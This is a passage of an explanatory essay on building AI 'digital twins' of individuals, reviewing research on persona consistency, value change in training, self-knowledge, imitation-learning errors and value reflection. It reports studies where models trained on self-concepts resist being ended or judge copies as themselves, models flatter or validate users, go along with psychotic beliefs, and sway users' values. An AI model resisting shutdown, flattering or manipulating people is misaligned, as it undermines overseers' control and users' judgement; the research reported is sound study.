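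Suppose a persona is described as a charity trustee who cares about donors. In four successive replies, she says that donors deserve honesty, that she has never reported anyone, that she would speak to Daniel first, and that reporting her old boss was the hardest thing she ever did. None of these replies conflicts with the description, so the prompt score is 1. The fourth reply contradicts the second, and because the formula takes the minimum, that one contradiction gives the fourth reply a zero. The line score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. If the judge also asked three questions after each reply and 9 of the 12 answers matched the description, the question score would be 0.75.

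Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using the prompt score as the reward. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far any one update can move the model. The model received the whole conversation so far as input and a reward for each reply. The prompt score rose by 58.5 per cent in open-ended conversation, 20.6 per cent for students and 37.6 per cent for patients. These must be relative gains, because the same model had scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 in an earlier test. If training started from about those scores, it raised them to roughly 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The score also stayed high in longer conversations. Supervised fine-tuning did less well on all three tasks.

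The model was scored on the measure it had trained on, so some improvement was to be expected. Human ratings of ten conversations also supported the gain, and the judge had earlier agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Another risk is that bland replies are easier to keep consistent. Before training, Llama's replies were more complex than those of another model, Mistral, but scored lower on most of the measures.

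None of the three formulas compares the twin with a real person. A twin whose description said that Maria never reports friends could score 1 on all of them and still be wrong in every conversation about Daniel. HumanLM's reward depended on what the person had written. Abdulhai and colleagues warn against treating consistent personas as faithful ones, and acknowledge that their reward may penalize changing one's mind for good reasons. If Daniel shows Maria that the invoices were a bookkeeping error, she should drop the idea of reporting him, but a twin trained too hard on consistency might not.

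### Whether heavy reinforcement learning undoes the character

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers than to shape their character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that enough of this training could make a model stop behaving like any character it was trained to have.

The argument concerns systems much more capable than people. Pretraining data contains no real examples of such a system, so post-training has no existing character to select. The model would have to extend the Assistant's values to situations and concepts that no human has considered. People also revise their values as they learn, but they do it by reflecting on experience, whereas the model's values would change through rewards for solving problems. According to the post, the two processes would probably lead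 to different values, even if they started from the same ones.

One commenter replies that capability would grow gradually, so the motives that training strengthened along the way should mostly persist. Another notes that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no wiser example to copy either. The post includes no experiment, and its conclusion depends on how values generalise, which nobody understands well.

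Marks and colleagues concede part of the point. They expect larger-scale post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They have the impression that the theory predicted chatbots' behaviour no worse in 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they think the theory could plausibly become much less useful.

A milder version of the problem could affect a twin today. If a developer rewarded Maria's twin for negotiating good terms, training would favour whatever messages secured them, including ones Maria would be ashamed to send.

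### How values move from stage to stage

Researchers can see when a character's values change in Olmo 3, a family of open models, because its developers released the model from every stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research programme, tested the version with 7 billion weights at five points in training. It used 43,960 queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A judge scored how far each reply favoured each value, and the value with the higher score counted as the winner.

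A Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking. It gives each value i a score s_i such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A value that scores 1 point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of their matches.

The model's ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer and gave more weight to values such as responding carefully to people who have been through trauma. DPO then reversed part of this, and the model began to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs, even though the developers had chosen the DPO data carefully.

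Reinforcement learning had little effect on Olmo, but Olmo is a small model, so this result doesn't refute the worry about heavy training. The study suggests that the effect was small because the training rewarded only checkable answers, not people's preferences.

Many of the apparent shifts in values may also be shifts in how often the model refuses to help. For some values, the reply that best expressed the value was often a refusal, so a model that refused more would seem to hold all of those values more strongly. The researchers wrote new queries that didn't invite refusals, but many values still shifted together.

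Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found similar links in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, when they fine-tuned models to express 15 values, one at a time. Training on one value also made models express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on every value made their language more human-like and made them more likely to validate and flatter the user.

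Nie and colleagues found much less spillover in *Survey-to-Behavior*, perhaps because they trained on single digits, while Arora and colleagues trained on conversational replies. A twin trained on Maria's messages would also learn from replies, so it could pick up her concern for donors and also become more flattering than she is.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) produced shifts with training data that contained no values. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. The answers covered when that thing would continue or end, but not whether this would be good or bad. Another model checked that they contained no preference, intention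 or value judgement.

The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things and keep the rest. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self:

| What "I" refers to | Change in how often the model rejected ending it (percentage points) | Copy judged to be the same self |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 70% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% |
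| Model family | +27 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% |

The untrained models judged a copy to be the same self less than 1 per cent of the time. The increases were mostly limited to what the models had learned to call "I", and the models often became more willing to approve changes to other things. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74 per cent of replies if an identical copy would take over, but in 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. Models that could recognise copies of themselves tended to build a successor as their own continuation when given control over it.

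These were choices between options in short written scenarios, so they don't show what a model would do with real control over a server. They do fit the persona selection model, because most characters in human writing who learn that they are about to end would prefer to continue. A twin could pick up preferences from plain facts about a person in the same way. If it learned only that Maria is a trustee and a churchgoer, it might also acquire the preferences of a typical churchgoing trustee. Whether that made the twin more or less accurate would depend on how typical she is.

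### Why a model's account of itself is poor evidence

A developer might try to learn what values a model has acquired by asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own conduct in nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer.

Each evaluation has many conditions. For giving in, the conditions are school and university subjects, and a model might abandon correct answers more often in law than in chemistry. Asked how often it would do so, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 per cent for every subject, which was wrong and gave no clue to where the risk was greatest. Averaged over models and evaluations, predictions correlated with measured behaviour as follows:

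| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing them | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

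Averaging several models' predictions partly cancels out their individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over a single prediction. It is fairer to compare models' predictions about themselves with predictions about AI agents in general, and the predictions about themselves were no better. A model's predictions also fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Models therefore seem to have a passable theory of how chatbots behave but almost no special knowledge of themselves.

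The models did have distinctive behaviour to describe. On tests of whether an agent would follow a company's policies, up to 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Larger models were no better at describing themselves, and models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned a model on records of its own conduct. This improved its predictions for that kind of behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing an earlier version of itself.

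A twin's statement that "I care about fairness to donors" may therefore be just a line that suits the character. The study did not include twins, and a model's descriptions of Maria might be more accurate than its descriptions of itself. But it is safer to test the twin in a situation where the value should make a difference, a test that the Falcon model failed in *Survey-to-Behavior*.

### When the assistant shows through

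The training that gives a chatbot a steady character can also make it worse at portraying anyone else. Marks and colleagues found a small but clear sign of this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message. In the message, a coin flip decides which task the user will give Claude. Heads means a simple sum about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the user gives the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the pretrained model assigned heads and tails about equal probability.

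The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task Claude prefers, and the words were the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote for someone else. This doesn't happen with all text, since Claude models usually continue other kinds of text much as a pretrained model would. But a prompted twin is an assistant writing someone else's words, so this kind of error could occur in any of its replies.

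Peng and colleagues' digital twins may have had the same problem, since their ideological bias and hyper-rationality would both suit a helpful assistant. The problem may affect even people who have published a great deal. The writer Gwern Branwen, for example, has complained that newer chatbots imitate him worse than older models did.

Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from telling an assistant to play a role, not from a general limit of language models. Across several conversation datasets in the dissertation, pretrained models predicted human utterances better than their assistant versions did. They also came closer to human turn-taking and to the variety of what people say.

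A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a developer can't simply tell it to play a particular person. Kang instead gives the model a first-person life story and lets it continue as the narrator. The model writes these stories itself in reply to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". A story can state the narrator's age and home town, and what the narrator dwells on can suggest their values.

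Kang imitates the participants in a real survey by matching each one to a story. The model estimates how likely a story's narrator is to have each of the participant's demographic traits, and the match score is the product of these probabilities. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9 and over 50 with probability 0.6, the score for a 55-year-old woman is 0.54. Kang then either gives each participant the highest-scoring story or chooses the set of one-to-one matches with the largest total score.

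With these stories, pretrained models reproduced the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than they did with earlier ways of assigning a persona, and their answers were more consistent with one another. Longer, interview-style stories worked better still, and the resulting personas showed some of the mistaken beliefs that American partisans have about each other. In games about sharing money, the personas favoured members of their own party, as people do.

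In what Kang's dissertation calls a tandem model, the pretrained model writes several possible replies and an assistant model picks the one that best fits the conversation. This keeps the pretrained model's more human wording and removes replies that make no sense, but the assistant could reintroduce its own preferences through its choices.

These results concern groups rather than individuals, since the narrators are invented people who share only traits such as age, sex or party with a participant. The twins in Park and colleagues' study also weaken the claim that assistants are the main cause of the problem, because they ran on chatbots and the interviews still made them considerably better at predicting individuals' attitudes.

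But neither they nor Peng and colleagues appear to have tried a pretrained model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining error comes from the assistant. A fair test would give the pretrained and assistant versions of one model the same real interviews and compare how well each ranks the participants on questions it hasn't seen. Maria could supply her own life story for such a test, and the model would be continuing an account she had actually given.

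## Value reflection and correction by the person

A life story, like a log, would describe the values Maria has lived by, some of which she might not choose if she thought about them. Most of her messages are quick replies to one friend about one problem, and she rarely asks herself whether she agrees with her own reasons as she types. Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, argues that everyday records soon stop revealing anything deep about a person, because people spend little time doing unusual things, answering strange hypothetical questions or reflecting on their preferences.

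A twin could therefore predict Maria's messages well and keep the same character in every conversation while following values she would give up after an hour's thought. Value reflection means examining one's values, resolving conflicts among them and deciding which to endorse. A developer who wants the twin to act for Maria can ask her to do this herself, or try to have a model do it for her.

### Desires about desires

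In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described part of what a log leaves out. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as Maria's desire to cover for Daniel. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire. For example, Maria may also wish she didn't want to cover for him. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

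Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and both take it. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The records of when each man took the drug could be identical, and a model trained only on those records couldn't tell the men apart.

The system in Samaradivakara and colleagues' smartwatch study could find participants' habits without help, but it needed the participants to flag the ones they wanted to change.

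A person may not have examined a second-order desire any more carefully than the desire it is about. Maria might wish she were tougher only because a former boss mocked her for being soft. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a way of testing such commitments against each other. A person starts from considered judgements, which are verdicts on particular cases that they reach calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a verdict conflict, the person can revise either one, and they keep revising until the two fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. He was writing about justice, but people can use the same method on their own values.

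The philosopher Norman Daniels developed a later version that also includes background knowledge. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this covers theories from fields such as psychology and economics, which need support of their own so that they can challenge even strong intuitions. The equilibrium is provisional, since new experience can upset it.

People can also want the wrong thing because they lack relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. On Railton's view, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of them would want them to want. Maria's log could at best record what she wanted given the facts she had, and her occasional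 discovery that she had been mistaken.

### Honesty, kind lies and the order of reflection

Suppose Maria often praises blunt honesty in her chats. When a friend is putting off bad news, she writes "just tell people". She also tells kind lies most weeks. She told her aunt she loved a hand-knitted scarf, and told her friend Tom his café plan was great when she expected it to fail.

Tom's café closes, and he mentions that he borrowed the money partly because his friends liked the plan. After thinking it over, Maria decides that she meant what she said about honesty, and that she told kind lies mostly to spare herself an awkward moment. So the next time her aunt knits something, Maria will look for something true to praise.

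If Maria's log contains 60 kind lies and six remarks in favour of honesty, and she later decides to stop telling such lies, counting the examples would have led to the wrong prediction. A model trained on the log would praise bluntness when the subject came up and keep telling kind lies, which would describe Maria accurately until she changed. A developer could not have fixed this by always trusting what she says over what she does, because she might instead have decided that her talk about bluntness was a pose.

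Maria might have reached that decision if she had remembered things in a different order. When her aunt was dying in hospital, Maria told her that her garden was doing well, although it had been dead for months, and she is sure this was right. Suppose honesty and kindness each start with 5 points of support in her mind. Each memory adds 2 points to the value it favours, but only 1 if the other value is already ahead, because she then tends to dismiss the memory as a special case.

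| Order of the memories | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Café, then hospital | Honesty 7, kindness 5 | Honesty 7, kindness 6 |
| Hospital, then café | Honesty 5, kindness 7 | Honesty 6, kindness 7 |

Both rows use the same two memories and the same rule for weighing them, but Maria ends up endorsing honesty in one and kindness in the other. The numbers are invented, but order does affect real reflection, even among experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas changed both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards.

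Even if such effects are mistakes that fuller reflection would remove, removing them doesn't guarantee a single answer. Maria could notice that she had discounted the second memory and give it full weight, but then the two values would tie at 7 points. Rawls left open whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone could reach it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes more recent attempts to study such questions with formal models and simulations, including whether different people's equilibria would converge.

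So there may be no fact for a model to get right about what Maria would endorse. She may still have commitments that hold whatever order the memories come in. For example, she might refuse to help Daniel deceive the donors, since they are still deciding whether to give. A developer could treat such commitments as endorsed and leave the scarf as an open question. For an open question, the twin should predict a spread of outcomes, and it should probably ask Maria before acting on any of them.

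### Whether a model can do the reflecting

Given Maria's log, a language model could easily imitate her reflection by listing her principles, finding the cases that conflict with them and proposing revisions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* develops a version of reflective equilibrium that researchers can run on language models, and associates it with greater accuracy and truthfulness. That is encouraging for questions with checkable answers. But Maria could make her values coherent by dropping either the bluntness or the kind lies, so a model couldn't use coherence alone to decide which to drop.

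There is also some doubt about whether a model's reasoning about values carries over into what it then says. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this on 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. They rewrote the situations so that none of them named a value, and gave each model three tasks:

- State whether advice in this situation should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten original values.
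- Reply to the person directly.
- Write out four steps of reasoning, then reply.

A judge built from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, labelled the values in each reply. The researchers compared these labels with the model's stated values using macro-F1. For each of the three labels, F1 combines how many of the reply's labels were correct with how many of the stated ones it reproduced, and macro-F1 is the average of the three scores. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On 500 of the situations, the results were:

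| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of them. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but that the reply doesn't follow. GPT-4o often mentioned self-interested values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. Security and universalism carried over to the reply more often. The researchers suspect that chatbot training teaches models to favour socially acceptable replies.

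Reasoning has a real but small effect. The researchers also measured the distance between the stated values and the reply. They scored each of the ten values as +1, 0 or −1 and divided the total difference by 20, the largest possible. Across all the situations, GPT-4o's distance was 0.169 without reasoning and 0.179 with it, or about 3.4 and 3.6 one-step differences over the ten values.

Some of those differences may not be failures. The analysis counts any value the reply doesn't mention as neutral, so a model that listed seven values it would encourage loses points if its reply has room for only three. People who reason carefully also sometimes change their minds, as Maria did about kind lies. A low score could mean that a model changed its mind in this way or that it ignored its own conclusions, although it would be odd if most models had good reasons for changes that reduced agreement.

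Correcting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. When other models compared GPT-4o's direct reply with its stated values and rewrote it, agreement rose from 0.451 to 0.539, and to 0.577 after a second attempt. Revising only the reasoning gave 0.431 and 0.444, close to the 0.432 without revision. The same judging method guided the rewriting and scored the results, which favours the rewritten replies. However, in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten reply 68 per cent of the time after the first attempt, excluding ties.

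Rakshit and colleagues studied the models' own values and didn't ask any model to reason as a particular person, so their results don't show how well a model could predict what Maria would conclude after reflecting on her values. The results do suggest that a developer who already had a list of values she endorsed should check the twin's messages against it, rather than rely on telling the twin to think about her values before it writes.

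### How errors grow, and how correction limits them

Asking Maria also helps with a problem that affects any system that learns by copying. In the log, every message she wrote followed other real messages. Once the twin is running, its replies follow its own earlier replies, which may be slightly unlike hers. A strange reply creates a situation the log doesn't cover, where the twin is more likely to make another mistake, as probably happened to the two models in *The Logistics Gap*.

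Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn to steer a car or play a video game by copying an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, when tested on situations that the expert got into. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, where no single step can cost more than 1. Then

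$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound contains T² because the learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake could spoil every step that follows. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so this worst-case bound allows the twin to get all 100 replies wrong. If every reply after the first mistake were also wrong, the twin would get about 37 of the 100 wrong on average, far more than the single error that a 1 per cent rate suggests.

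Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation). To apply it to Maria's twin, the developer would train a first version on her log and let it hold some conversations. Maria would read them and write what she would have said at each point, including after the twin's mistakes. The developer would add her answers to the training data, retrain the twin on all of it, and repeat. The twin would gradually learn what she would do in the situations it tends to create.

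If the learner's error rate is ε on its own situations, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

(DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.) u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Tε is 1 in the example, so the extra cost is at most u. If the twin sends Daniel a clumsy joke, Maria could fix it in a message or two, and u would be small. If it tells the treasurer about the invoices before Maria has decided to, she can't take that back. In the worst case u is as large as T, and correction doesn't improve on the first bound.

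Later work has made the contrast between copying and correction less sharp. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to fine-tune a model on Maria's replies. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model can represent that behaviour exactly, the model's total error can grow only in proportion to T, even if nobody queries the expert. They also show that, without further assumptions, querying the expert can't improve on this.

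Maria doesn't meet those conditions. She doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, and Foster and colleagues find that the T² growth can return when an expert's answers vary, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. It is also unlikely that any model can represent her exactly. When none can, there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can reduce the growth of errors, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that, in the worst case, even a learner that can question the expert can't avoid the T² growth.

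The theory therefore guarantees little about a twin either way, but errors do seem to build up in practice. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) finds that language models carrying out long tasks drift further from the expert's examples as a task goes on. It uses a method based on DAgger, in which the learner begins a task and an expert finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger to programming tasks. In both cases the expert is another language model, which can supply corrections continuously. Maria would have to supply 2,000 corrections for just twenty conversations of 100 replies each, and DAgger needs more after every round of training.

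The developer could still learn more from her corrections than from the same number of messages in her log, because the developer can choose the situations, including ones that may not have come up in the log, such as a friend committing fraud.

But DAgger treats whatever the expert does as correct. If Maria reads that Tom has asked the twin about his café and types a kind lie, "sounds amazing!!", the twin will learn to tell kind lies in more situations. To bring the twin closer to her considered values, and not just to the answers she gives, the developer would have to ask what she wishes she would say and give her time to think about it.

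### Twins that keep asking

Branwen's *Guardian Angels* proposes to make such questioning permanent. Each user would have a model that trains on their emails, chats and past sessions, and continues training as new text arrives. When the model could not confidently predict what the user would want, it would ask, then train on the answer to avoid asking again. Branwen expects many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

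The system would choose questions by training several versions of the model and finding cases where their predictions differ. If half predicted that Maria would lend her brother money and half predicted that she wouldn't, her answer would provide one bit of information. If 95 per cent made the same prediction, her answer would provide 0.29 bits on average. This method uses her time well, since one hard case can provide as much information as dozens of ordinary messages. However, it only measures uncertainty about what she will say. If every version correctly predicted that she would praise Tom's café, the system would never ask whether she wanted to.

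Branwen suspects that differences between people in personality and moral values are fairly simple and might take only kilobits of information to describe, in which case a few thousand good questions could be enough. Wyeth suspects that a person's values may be about as complicated as their whole mind, in which case there would always be more to ask. Neither has shown that their view is correct.

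Branwen argues that the system's values only have to drift slowly enough not to matter within one lifetime, because the user is there to correct it. He doesn't claim to solve the general problem of keeping an AI system's values stable. He also says that the system should help users develop their ideals and not just copy the ones they have. That would bring it closer to value reflection than ordinary imitation is, but he gives far more detail on how the system would learn preferences than on how it would help someone revise them.

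*Guardian Angels* describes a plan and reports no results. In summer 2026, Branwen was exploring a prototype that would fine-tune a model on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat messages. He has a commercial interest in the idea, having founded a startup to build these systems, and he expects early customers to pay more than $1,000 a month. He would judge the prototype mainly by how well it predicts his recent comments. As with Maria's log, that score would depend mostly on style and subject matter, so it could improve a great deal without the model learning much about his values.

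In *Sideloading*, Alexey Turchin (2024) describes a system that he built and that only he has scored. Sideloading means making a model of a living person and improving it with that person's corrections. Turchin wrote a file of roughly 300,000 tokens of facts about himself, with the most predictive facts first, and put as much of it as would fit into the prompts of several chatbots, without changing their weights. He also prepared a file of memories, mainly from 15 years of diaries, and another of chat messages as examples of his style.

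He then questioned the model about his life and work. When it got a fact wrong, he added the right one to the file, and when it sounded wrong, he added a rule, such as to be less rude. After about a month, he estimated that it got 70 per cent of facts right and captured 20 per cent of his manner, which he calls "vibe". He put its ability to produce original insights in his style at near zero.

These are rough impressions, which Turchin based mostly on whether each answer sounded like him. He also showed samples to two friends. He notes that he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers, so the 70 per cent is weak evidence of how the model would handle unexpected questions. The models are two years old, and newer ones would probably do better. He did not score values separately. They would have affected his rating for manner, and the errors he describes there may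 involve values. The model made him more aggressive and vulgar than he is, probably because of stereotypes about men of his age and nationality.

His experience does show that a person can correct a twin quickly when its errors are easy to describe, such as a wrong date, which takes one line to fix. Maria would find it harder to explain to a twin when she thinks a kind lie is acceptable, and she might have to work that out for herself first.

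### When asking changes the answer

Turchin saw a risk that he would pick up his model's habits after reading many of its answers. He could also become worse at judging what sounded like him as he tired.

Values can shift in a similar way, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) recruited 200 US adults and showed them, one at a time, three dilemmas that other people had posted online. Each was a choice between personal ambition or freedom and duties to others, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then answered a different 19 of the 57 items on Schwartz's questionnaire.

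For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. The main outcome was how highly participants rated openness to change and self-interest compared with conservation and concern for others.

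People who had talked to a chatbot moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), compared with those who had only read the text. Most of the shift came from self-interest, and all three chatbots produced it. How much people liked or trusted their chatbot didn't predict how far they moved. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

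The study is good evidence that a conversation can influence someone's stated priorities even when the chatbot is meant to avoid this. It doesn't show that the conversations changed anyone's lasting values. Participants were advising strangers and might be influenced less when a decision is their own, but that is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that shifted people's reported values by small to medium amounts, usually deliberately. In one of these experiments, the effect of a 30-minute exercise was still present four weeks later.

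Even a shift that fades within minutes could be a problem for a twin that trains on Maria's answers. Suppose the twin discusses the Daniel problem with her and then asks how much her reputation matters. She rates it a little higher than she would have that morning. Her priorities soon return to normal, but the twin has already trained on the higher rating. It may bring up her reputation again in the next conversation, and her answers could shift a little further each time. The twin would appear to be getting better at predicting her.

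If the twin never discussed Maria's values with her, she would be left with values she has never examined. Friends, books and therapists also influence people's reflection, and Maria may well want help with hers. But a friend usually can't act in her name based on what she said. A developer could reduce the twin's influence on her answers by collecting them before the twin offers any considerations, then asking again some days later with the considerations in a different order. If her answer depends on whether she or the twin spoke first, the twin should not treat it as settled.

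### Accepting a flattering portrait

Maria's approval of the finished twin is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality sketch that he said was based on a test they had taken. Every student received the same sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Participants in the chat study by Yun and colleagues also sometimes came to accept a model's account of their values after reading its explanation.

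Flattery probably makes this worse, although the evidence about twins is anecdotal. Turchin describes a blogger who asked ChatGPT for a post in an exaggerated version of the blogger's own style. Turchin thought the result flattered the blogger by overstating how distinctive that style was, and he got a similar result when he tried it on himself. Branwen wants a system whose work makes its user think "that is what I would have said—but better", and says only the user can judge whether it does. But a user who enjoys the comparison would be a poor judge of whether the system had modeled them accurately or just improved on them.

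For values, accuracy and flattery are hard to separate even in principle. If the twin describes Maria as someone who puts donors before friends, she may like the description because it is true, because it is pleasant, or because she wants to become that person. Frankfurt distinguishes between having a desire and wanting to have it. By that distinction, Maria's wish to become that person is a fact about her values, and a good twin should reflect it. It would therefore be wrong to reject every description that is kinder than her record.

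A developer could show her several portraits without saying where they came from. One would be based on her answers, another would be the same but with each trait made a little more admirable, and a third would describe somebody else. If she preferred the admirable one, the developer could ask whether she would want the twin to act on it when that would make things harder for her, for instance by telling the treasurer about Daniel this week, under her name.
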